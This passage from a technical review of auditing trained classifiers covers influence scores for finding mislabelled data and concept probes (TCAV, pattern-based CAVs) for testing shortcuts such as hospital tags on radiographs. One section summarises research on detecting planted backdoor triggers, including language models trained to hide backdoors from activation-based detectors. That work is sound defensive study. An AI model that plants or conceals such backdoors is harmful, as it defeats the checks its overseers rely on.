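Self-influence becomes much less useful once the network has memorised the wrong labels. With the usual classification loss, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it has a factor of $(1-p)^2$, which falls from 0.25 to 0.0001 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

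*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested self-influence on networks that had fitted at least 99% of their wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by human annotators, with 40% of the labels wrong, self-influence separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of 0.75 for one network and 0.73 for another. TracIn, which added up self-influence over checkpoints saved during training, reached 0.93 and 0.95, because the early checkpoints were saved before the network had memorised the errors.

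For auditors who have only the final model, the team proposes a "label-swap audit". It takes the absolute values of an example's gradient and divides them by their sum. This removes the size of the gradient and keeps its pattern, which shows where training on the example would change the network most. The audit averages the patterns in each class and finds the other class whose average is closest to the example's pattern. It then recomputes the pattern with that class as the label, and flags the example if the new label fits better.

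Across 22 combinations of network and image labels, the audit had an average AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.935 for TracIn and 0.827 for self-influence from the final model. On text, TracIn scored slightly higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.72 for the audit. The audit was better at finding obvious errors than subtle ones. In one dataset with 100 classes, it caught 54% of the labels that named an unrelated class but only 28% of those that named a related one. Retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random images changed it by less than two points.

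### Influence on a validation set

Rival scores measure how a training example affects a validation set, a separate collection of examples with labels the auditor trusts. Marginal influence adds up the example's influence $I(z,v_j)$ on all $m$ validation examples, and average absolute influence ignores the signs:

$$\mathrm{MI}(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}I(z,v_j)\qquad \mathrm{AAI}(z)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|I(z,v_j)|$$

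Suppose a training image of a healthy knee is mislabelled as severe. It helps the network on two severe validation images, with influence scores of 0.5 and 0.3, and hurts it on two healthy ones, with scores of −0.4 each. Its marginal influence, the sum of these scores, is 0 because the positive and negative scores cancel, but its average absolute influence is 0.4. An ordinary image with four scores of 0.1 has a marginal influence of 0.4 and an average absolute influence of 0.1, so the two measures rank the images in opposite orders. A third score, GD-class, sums the influence on each class separately and keeps the lowest total, which is −0.8 for the mislabelled image.

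Averaging only over examples that the network gets wrong also limits cancellation. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) did this to look for labelling errors concentrated in one class. They relabelled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a training set as 4s and averaged each training image's influence over all misclassified test images. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the false 4s and only 0.4% of the correctly labelled digits, a precision of about 96%.

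The method performed much worse on chest radiographs. The team had changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. For one misclassified patient, three of the ten most harmful training images had a false label. Others showed odd patterns or artefacts. The network was larger, and the team approximated its Hessian using only the last layer.

### Which faults the scores find

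In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) compared self-influence with marginal influence, average absolute influence and GD-class, computing all four with TracIn. They used image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and tabular datasets (Jannis, Forest Cover and Epsilon). They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-20, ConvNeXt and vision transformer on the images, and trained a transformer, a ResNet and a simple multilayer network from scratch on the tabular data. They planted one kind of fault at a time, usually in 10% of the training data, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

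| Planted fault | How the team created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform label noise | Changed random labels to any other class | Self-influence worked best |
| Class-dependent label noise | Changed labels of one class to one other class | Self-influence did substantially worse |
| Near cluster, in tables | Thinned out one class until it was rare | Detected only in Epsilon, which has two classes |
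| Far cluster, in images | Added items of one class from another collection, all with the same label | No score worked |
| Outliers, in images | Changed the brightness or added stripes | No score worked |

Myrtakis and colleagues conclude that self-influence is effective for uniform label noise when more than 10% of the labels are wrong. It did worse with fewer errors, partly because correct labels then make up a larger share of the flagged images. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. With 100 errors in 1,000 images, it flags 80 wrong labels and 45 correct ones, a precision of 64%. With 10 errors, it flags 8 wrong labels and about 50 correct ones, a precision of 14%.

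Marginal influence did worst, which the team attributes to cancellation. The ranking rule may also have contributed, because the paper treats high totals as suspicious even though a positive score in its sign convention means that an example helps.

For the near clusters, F1 was close to zero in Jannis and Forest Cover, the two tables with more than two classes. Yet after the first of ten passes through the training data, self-influence had picked out every member of the rare class in Jannis. In Forest Cover, F1 started at 0.6 and then fell. TracIn adds up the scores over all ten passes, which hid this early signal. These examples were rare but correctly labelled, so they were not errors.

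### Why a foreign cluster goes unnoticed

In the experiments with far clusters, ResNet-20 classified the foreign images with 100% accuracy. It had learned, for example, to label one kind of clothing as a digit. Similarly, if a training set of knees contains 50 elbows, all labelled as severe, the network can learn to label elbows as severe. If one elbow is removed, the network can still learn this from the other 49, so the loss on the removed elbow hardly changes and its self-influence is low. A single elbow, or 50 with random labels, would have higher self-influence.

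Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, show the same problem with a curve fitted to a few points. Removing one point that had two close neighbours did not change the curve, so leave-one-out assigned that point no influence, even on a test point right beside it. An auditor would have to know which points belong to a cluster before measuring their combined effect.

Myrtakis and colleagues computed influence from the last layer only, which limits the far-cluster result because other layers may have retained some trace of the foreign images. Still, an auditor who suspects such a cluster does better to look through prototypes, since a large enough cluster gets its own prototype, or to use outlier scores that do not depend on the loss, such as those of PCX.

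### Better self-influence scores

Several methods from 2025 improve the detection of wrong labels. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff-In, which estimates how an example's influence changes from one training step to the next and adds up the changes. Unlike TracIn, Diff-In accounts for the curvature of the loss, but it still needs only gradients.

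They changed 20% of the labels in three image collections and 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems they used to fine-tune the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of errors among the highest-ranked 20% of examples. A random ranking would score 20%.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 28.7% | 21.2% | 19.5% | 28.4% |
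| Self-influence, influence function | 42.2% | 21.1% | 19.1% | 67.2% |
| Self-influence, TracIn | 79.5% | 76.3% | 46.4% | 78.4% |
| Validation influence, Diff-In | 84.3% | 87.9% | 47.2% | 85.8% |
| Self-influence, Diff-In | 91.4% | 88.2% | 53.6% | 86.1% |

Self-influence beat validation influence on all four datasets, although the margin was tiny on two of them. On images, methods that follow the training process did far better than influence functions computed from the final model, which is consistent with the effect of memorisation.

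Other improvements were smaller or started from a weaker baseline. Li, Le and colleagues learned how much weight to give each layer's gradients (*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, 2025). On ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, this raised TracIn's AUC from 0.54 to 0.61 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.71 to 0.84 for a vision transformer. Yang and colleagues gradually changed the training labels from a neutral baseline to their actual values and added up the influence along the way. Their method's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.736, compared with 0.728 for TRAK. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for the randomness of training and found wrong labels in MNIST about as well as TracIn.

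All of these experiments used randomly planted wrong labels or answers, the kind of error that self-influence already detected best. The results therefore give no reason to expect better detection of foreign clusters.

### Inputs that no trusted example accounts for

Influence can also help detect anomalous inputs that arrive after training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) flags an input if the network's behaviour on it has little in common with its behaviour on a small set of trusted examples. The method needs the final model but no training data.

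The method makes many slightly altered copies of the network's parameters and records each copy's loss on every trusted example and on the new input, using the original network's prediction as the new input's label. Suppose four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted image. If their losses on a new image are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, which suggests that the network processes both images in the same way. If their losses on the new image are 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the correlation is 0. For image classifiers, one version of the method averages the correlations within each class of trusted images and takes the highest average. If this value is low, the method flags the input as anomalous.

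The main test used backdoors, shortcuts that an attacker plants by adding training images with a trigger, such as a small checkerboard. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence by how much it reduced successful attacks without lowering normal accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no benefit. When 5% of the training data carried the trigger, their best version for single inputs averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1%, it averaged only 0.63, compared with 0.59. These ratings assume the best possible threshold for each case, which someone using the method would not know.

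In language models, the method detected triggered inputs with an AUC of at least 0.98, even when the models had been trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine activations. It takes more computation than those detectors, and its accuracy depends on the trusted set. If the engineer's trusted radiographs include severe cases that the network recognises by their hospital tag, a new image that the network misjudges because of its tag will correlate with them and appear normal.

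### Rare examples with correct labels

A high score means that an example has little support from the rest of the data, so rare examples with correct labels can also score high. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) show this in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, using detectors based on a classifier's confidence. They trained a spam filter on text messages, 90% of them legitimate, with labels from simple keyword rules. The five most suspicious messages were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. Removing all five would have left the filter with even fewer examples of spam.

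This happens because classifiers tend to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. Calibration adjusts the confidence to match how often the classifier is right, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Across 19 text and tabular datasets, uncalibrated detectors removed rare classes faster than the rest of the data, while calibrated ones removed both at about the same rate. Calibration also improved the classifiers trained on the remaining data, and a few dozen examples were enough to do it. Chibane and colleagues tested only linear classifiers and did not test self-influence. The same risk probably applies to self-influence, because it also depends on confidence through the factor $1-p$.

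Calibrating by class does not necessarily protect a rare group within a class. If the network recognises severe arthritis by the hospital tag, it will fit the few untagged severe cases poorly, and they may rank near the top of the list. Deleting them automatically would remove the examples that contradict the shortcut.

### Examples that break a spurious correlation

An auditor can also search for such examples to give them more weight. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from the idea that a network uses a shared rule for examples that follow a spurious correlation and memorises the exceptions one by one, so its predictions for the exceptions should change more easily when the input is perturbed. The test blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. It needs neither group labels nor checkpoints from early training.

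On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the test flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. It also flagged 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Birds on their usual background are much more numerous, so only 169 of the 462 flagged images were true exceptions, a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%.

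Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network so that all four groups appeared equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The many false alarms did little harm because they only gave some ordinary images extra weight. Deleting the flagged images instead would have removed most of the waterbirds on land from the training data.

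This result comes from a single run on one dataset, with one blur strength and no comparison with other methods. The type of disturbance probably matters too. Blur removes the fine details of a bird but leaves the colour and broad shapes of the background, so a prediction based on the background does not change. On the radiographs, blur could erase the letters on a hospital tag, so the test might flag the tagged images that follow the shortcut instead of the exceptions.

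## Testing for a suspected bias with concept probes

If the engineer already suspects the hospital tag, she can test for it directly. She first uses a linear probe to find out whether the network's activations contain information about the tag, then uses testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to estimate whether that information affects the grade. Both methods work on a trained network and require neither retraining nor access to its training data. The concept also doesn't need a location in the image. *From Hope to Safety*, by Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, represents the overall brightness of hand radiographs as a concept.

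### From example images to a direction

The engineer collects perhaps 60 radiographs with a tag and 60 without. She runs them all through the network and records their activations at one layer. If the layer is convolutional, she flattens each image's grid of activations into one long list. She then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. For an activation $a$, the classifier computes $w\cdot a+b$ and predicts "tag" if the result is positive. The weights $w$ form a vector at right angles to the boundary between the sets, pointing towards the tagged images. The concept activation vector (CAV) for the tag is this vector scaled to length 1.

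*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and TCAV. An auditor can test any concept they have examples of, even if it was never a label in the training data. For example, Kim and colleagues studied the class "dumbbell" using 30 pictures per concept from an image search.

The linear classifier is the probe, and its accuracy on held-out images shows how easily the concept can be read from the layer. If that accuracy is close to chance, the direction is meaningless and the engineer should not compute a TCAV score. When the concept is rare, she should use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it. If 5% of the images have a tag, a classifier that always predicts "no tag" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

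A highly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. An early layer may respond to letters of any kind while later layers ignore them. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) tested for speakers' gender, age and first language in two networks that grade the spoken English of language learners. One network uses a transcript, and the other also processes the audio. The researchers found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a concept did not reliably predict how much the concept influenced the grade. They therefore suspect bias only if a probe can detect an irrelevant concept and the concept's direction also raises or lowers the grade. As a control, they included proficiency levels, which should influence the grade, so a working method should detect that influence. The engineer could use the narrowed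 joint as a control in the same way.

### The TCAV score, worked by hand

Let $h_k(a)$ be the score for class $k$ as a function of the layer's activation, and let $v$ be the CAV. The sensitivity of an image $x$ to the concept is the directional derivative, the rate at which the class score rises as the activation moves slightly in the direction of the CAV:

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_k(a(x)+\epsilon v)-h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v$$

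The TCAV score is the share of images in the class with a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\text{images of class }k\text{ with }S(x)>0}{\text{all images of class }k}$$

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the CAV for the tag is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five radiographs of severe arthritis:

| Radiograph | Gradient of the score for "severe" | Sensitivity to the tag |
|---|---|---|
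| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.00 |
| B | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.20 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70 |
| E | (−0.2, −0.3) | −0.12 − 0.24 = −0.36 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5. A score near 1 means moving in the concept direction raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. A score near 0.5 means there is no consistent effect. Radiograph B counts as much as radiograph A, although its sensitivity is 25 times smaller.

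### Comparing the score with random directions

A linear classifier returns a direction for any two sets of images, even two random ones, and that direction also has a TCAV score. In the example, a random direction scores 3/5 or more exactly half of the time, so a score of 3/5 is no evidence that the network uses the tag.

Even a score of 1 can be meaningless. In many networks, the class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations. The gradient at that layer is then the same for every image, so almost any direction scores either 0 or 1.

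Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images as the negative examples each time. If the direction is meaningful, the scores should be consistent. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, given the spread of the scores, and halve the significance level as a Bonferroni correction. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly rejected the concept.

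Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare the scores with those of random CAVs instead. Each random CAV comes from a classifier trained to separate one set of random images from another, and the average score of these CAVs is the baseline. This is safer than assuming a baseline of 0.5, because images with a sensitivity of exactly zero count as not positive. If a tenth of the images have zero sensitivity to every direction, random directions will score 0.45 on average.

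A negligible effect can be statistically significant over 500 runs, as it can in distribution tests on large samples, so the auditor should also look at the size of the score. The runs also share the same concept images, so a flaw in those images affects every run and the test cannot reveal it.

### Gender and race in early image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers of the time. Neither had been trained with labels for gender or race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to the concept of one racial group. Race had a stronger influence in layers closer to the output.

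Many of these tests used relative CAVs, which replace the random images with examples of competing concepts. For example, the direction for stripes came from a classifier trained to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. Related concepts such as brown and black hair tend to have similar CAVs, and comparing them directly brings out the difference.

Nobody knew for certain how much these networks relied on gender or race, so the team also ran an experiment in which they could check the answer. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. The captions played the same role as the hospital tag. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each had relied on the captions. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture and had high TCAV scores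 for it. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too.

TCAV helped explain an error in a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded level 1 as level 2. For level 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for a kind of aneurysm that is more common at level 2.

### Sensitive attributes in language models

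In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer fitted CAVs for gender, race, religion and disability to the embeddings of several language models. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text. The table gives the average F1 score for recognising these attributes in a collection of texts, with CAVs fitted on either other texts from the same collection or a different collection.

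| Texts | CAVs from the same collection | CAVs from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (gender only) | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Online comments | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Stereotypical sentences | – | 0.37 |
| Tweets (dialect) | – | 0.08 |

The direction for gender worked poorly outside the biographies, so the 0.91 alone would mislead an auditor into concluding that the models have a clear direction for gender. The result for tweets has a more specific cause. The CAVs for race came from texts that mention race, but the labels on the tweets recorded whether the writer used African American English, and a text can mention race without using African American English, or use it without mentioning race.

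CAVs also worked better for groups that appeared often in the training texts. As an alternative, the team built directions from short lists of words that describe each group, without training a classifier. These directions worked better for marginalised groups than for majority groups, but no method gave convincing results without further adjustment. These results concern whether an attribute can be read from the embeddings, and don't show whether a system that uses the embeddings would base a decision on it.

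### Choosing the concept images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of images matters. They fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with each of two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes worked well with both, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Yet the two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag" and −0.02 for "rock".

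A likely reason is that the collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Other concept methods had the same problem. One explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using concept images that resemble the network's training data.

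If the images with and without the concept differ in some other way, the CAV can represent that difference instead. appliedAI TransferLab's *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a review of the TCAV paper, gives the example of a concept "male" that actually represents a person in a suit. If all the tagged radiographs came from one hospital and all the others from elsewhere, the engineer's CAV could represent the scanner. She can avoid this by taking both sets from the same hospital, or by using copies of the tagged images with the tag covered as the set without the concept. Even with well-chosen images, a CAV can also represent a concept that the network has linked to the intended one.

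The position of the concept in the images also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes, with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". A CAV from images with stripes on the left scored high for this class, while a CAV from images with stripes on the right often scored no differently from the baseline. If the tag is always in the upper left corner of the concept images, the CAV may miss the network's response to tags elsewhere.

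Nicolson and colleagues also tried CAVs on a melanoma classifier, using 70 images per concept. They tested medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, and possible shortcuts, such as rulers and dark corners. With random skin images as negative examples, probes for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as free of the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should have pointed in different directions, were then more similar to each other than to any other concept's CAV. Both used the same negative examples, so they probably represented the difference from those images more than the features themselves. The team concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. An auditor can check for this problem by comparing the CAVs of concepts whose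 relationship is known.

### Choosing the layer

Kim and colleagues compared probe accuracies across layers and found that probes can detect simple concepts such as colours in every layer, but detect objects and people better in later ones. An auditor looking for a ruler or a metal token might therefore prefer a late layer. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee a reliable TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues found that probes for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer they tested of an ImageNet classifier. Yet TCAV indicated that stripes raised the classifier's scores for "tiger" and "leopard" when applied to one late layer, and indicated no effect when applied to earlier layers.

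In the melanoma classifier, the TCAV score for rulers was above the baseline in one layer and below it in another, although the probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The team therefore could not tell whether a ruler made the network more or less likely to predict melanoma.

To find out how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, when half of the layers are above the baseline and half below, to 1, when all are on the same side. For 16 concepts and six classes in the ImageNet classifier, the average was 0.87, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. The engineer should also report the results for every layer she tests, because choosing one after seeing the scores would let her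 pick the answer she expected.

### Directions that change between runs

A CAV also depends on which random images are used as negative examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that its variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. They proved this for several kinds of classifier and confirmed it on images, text and tables. Using four times as many random images therefore roughly halves the standard deviation. Random images are easy to add because they need no labels. Concept images do need them, and Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts, has about 50 examples per concept on average.

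A TCAV score can vary even when the direction is stable. Radiograph B has a sensitivity of only 0.04, so a slight change in the CAV can make it negative. If many images have sensitivities near zero, the score can keep changing between runs no matter how many random images the auditor uses. Averaging the scores of $s$ separate runs reduces the variance in proportion to $1/s$.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question this usual remedy. Dividing 1,000 random images among 20 runs leaves 50 for each, which makes every CAV noisier. They instead fit a single CAV with all the images and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

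$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi\big(\alpha S(x_i)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the class, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With $\alpha=5$, radiograph A counts as 1, but radiograph B counts as 0.58, and the score for the five images falls from 0.6 to 0.55. A larger $\alpha$ brings the result closer to the ordinary score. Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, Schnoor and colleagues derived a value of $\alpha$ that gives the same average score as the repeated runs, with no more variance. The gradual count makes the score less noisy, but random directions also receive scores, so the auditor still needs a baseline.

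### Pattern-based CAVs

The direction that best separates two sets of images can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, and a tag in the image adds 1 to the first and leaves the second unchanged, so the true concept direction is (1, 0). The image's brightness adds $d$ to both numbers. An untagged image then has the activation $(d,d)$ and a tagged one $(1+d,d)$.

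Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the brightness and leaves 1 for images with a tag and 0 for images without one. A linear classifier can therefore separate the images perfectly with the direction (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient of the score for "severe" is (1, 2), adding a tag raises the score at a rate of 1, but the classifier's CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.71 − 1.42 = −0.71, which wrongly suggests that the tag counts against severe arthritis.

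Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose pattern-based CAVs to avoid this error. For a yes-or-no concept, the pattern-based CAV points from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it:

$$v_{\text{pattern}}\propto\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}$$

If both sets are equally bright on average, the brightness cancels in the subtraction and the result is (1, 0), as it should be.

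Dreyer and colleagues measured the improvement by adding a known bias to images and recording how the activations changed. The biases were a timestamp on photographs, extra brightness on hand radiographs, and an almost invisible message in the pixel values of skin images. In one network, the pattern-based CAVs had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for CAVs from linear classifiers.

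Better directions also improved TCAV scores. Pahde and colleagues created artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or wings, and varied all the other parts at random. A network could recognise a class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, compared with only one network when the CAVs came from linear classifiers.

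Pattern-based CAVs do not correct for badly chosen images. If the tagged radiographs are also brighter by 1 on average, the difference between the averages is (2, 1), which mixes the tag with brightness. The classifier's normal vector is still better for detecting whether a particular image contains the concept, because that task depends on separating the two sets.

Labroo and colleagues tried to find cleaner directions with sparse autoencoders, which represent activations with a few active units out of many. Probes detected the concepts more easily in these units. But when the team translated the directions back into the original layer, the measured effect on the grade was weaker, especially in layers with few dimensions.

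### How many concepts to test

An auditor with a large labelled collection could test hundreds of concepts, but people can't make good use of a list that long. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to work with explanations that listed concepts and their weights. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when the explanation listed eight, but only 57% when it listed 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. Even with eight, they predicted the network's output correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw example images instead.

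Some concepts also make poor explanations because they are harder to recognise than the class itself. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a linear classifier to learn than "bathroom". A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs is unlikely to rely mainly on identifying the bathtub first. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

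A long list also requires a stricter significance level, about 0.0016 for 32 concepts. The engineer is therefore better off with a short list that includes the tag, the scanner and the patient's sex, with the narrowed joint as a control.

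## Telling what a model uses from what merely correlates

The concepts on the engineer's short list tend to occur together. A hospital with its own tag also has its own scanner, and it may treat more women or more severe cases. Testing one concept at a time can therefore flag the tag when the network uses the scanner, or flag both when it uses neither. To interpret such results, the engineer has to work out which of the information in a layer the network uses, and separate the effect of each concept from the effects of the others.

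### Readable information that a network does not use

Some information passes through a network simply because it is in the input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give an extreme example in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their network received 32 yes-or-no values. Before any training, a linear probe could read one of these values from the next-to-last layer with at least 98% accuracy.

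Training does not reliably remove information that the task doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recognised the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. Without these, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again whether or not tense could help.

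In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly measured how much the language model BERT uses a given property to predict words. They took the activations from which BERT makes its predictions, erased every direction that let a probe read the property, and counted how many words BERT still got right. Probes could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. After this information was erased, BERT still predicted 94% of words correctly. Erasing detailed parts of speech, which probes read with 90% accuracy, lowered BERT's accuracy to 12%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property reduced BERT's accuracy.

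The same distinction applies to image networks. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well a probe can read traces of cameras and file compression and how much those traces interfere with recognition. To measure interference from compression, they classified each image by its nearest neighbours twice, first when the images of the correct class shared its compression settings and then when the images of the wrong classes did. The interference is the gap in accuracy between the two runs. They used a similar comparison for camera settings. Networks trained on photographs whose captions correlated more strongly with camera settings showed more interference, but probe accuracy followed no clear pattern.

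### False alarms from correlated concepts

Suppose an audit set contains 500 men and 500 women, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women have a high income. The network uses sex, and one of its layers consists of a single number, 1 for men and 0 for women. A probe that predicts a high income for 1 and a low income for 0 will be right 80% of the time. Because the layer has only one number, the CAVs for income and sex point in the same direction and get the same TCAV score, so TCAV can't tell which one the network uses. But two men with different incomes have the same activation, so income cannot affect the prediction.

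A probe can also predict a concept the network never learned if that concept correlates with the label. A network that grades arthritis well has to represent severity. If a new hospital puts tags mainly on severe cases, a probe can predict the tag from the network's representation of severity, even if the network never saw a tag in training.

Nicolson and colleagues produced such a false alarm with artificial images of coloured shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape. When they made triangles the only shape that could be red, the TCAV score for red also became high. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it is unlikely to have relied on their colour.

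A probe can rely on a correlated concept even when the target concept alone would separate the examples perfectly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for probes that leave the widest possible gap between examples with and without a concept. Suppose the first number in an activation depends only on the tag and the second only on severity. Tagged images have the activations (1, 1) and (3, −1), and untagged ones have (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first number separates them perfectly, with a distance of 1 between the boundary and the nearest example. Using the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead raises this distance to 1.41, so the widest-gap probe weights severity and the tag equally.

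Erasing that direction would also damage the information about severity. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that a drop in accuracy after erasing a concept does not prove that the network used the concept. This warning casts more doubt on the result for parts of speech than on the result for phrase beginnings, where accuracy did not drop. However, Elazar and colleagues tested for such damage by giving the erased property back to the model and retraining its output layer, which restored accuracy to 93% for parts of speech.

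### Forcing concept directions apart

One remedy is to fit the CAVs for all concepts together and penalise any overlap between them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top}-I\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for fitting the CAVs. The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, so $CC^{\top}$ contains their cosine similarities, and the penalty is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles. With moderate values of $\alpha$, the directions for 40 attributes of celebrity faces became almost perpendicular and still detected their concepts about as well as before, but large values made detection much worse.

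To test the method on a shortcut, the team put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They tried to stop the trained network from using the timestamp by subtracting the timestamp's direction from the activations. With an ordinary CAV, this helped slightly on images with timestamps but greatly lowered accuracy on clean images, because it also removed related concepts. With the perpendicular CAV, the network did well on both kinds of image.

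Perpendicular directions are therefore useful for removing a shortcut but less suited to finding out whether one exists. The penalty makes the directions perpendicular even if the network itself doesn't separate the concepts. A layer with only one number cannot have separate directions for sex and income. In a larger layer, income would get its own direction whether or not the network used it.

### How ICON decomposition divides the variance

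In August 2026, Rane and colleagues published ICON decomposition, which examines all the listed concepts together. While a probe predicts a concept from a layer's activations, ICON works in the opposite direction and measures how much of the variance in the activations each concept explains, given the others.

The auditor first records the layer's activation and the value of every concept for each image in the audit set. The auditor also includes the outcome the network is meant to predict, such as the severity of arthritis, as a variable. This allows a concept that merely accompanies severe disease to be compared with severity itself as an explanation for the activations. ICON rescales all the variables and activations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

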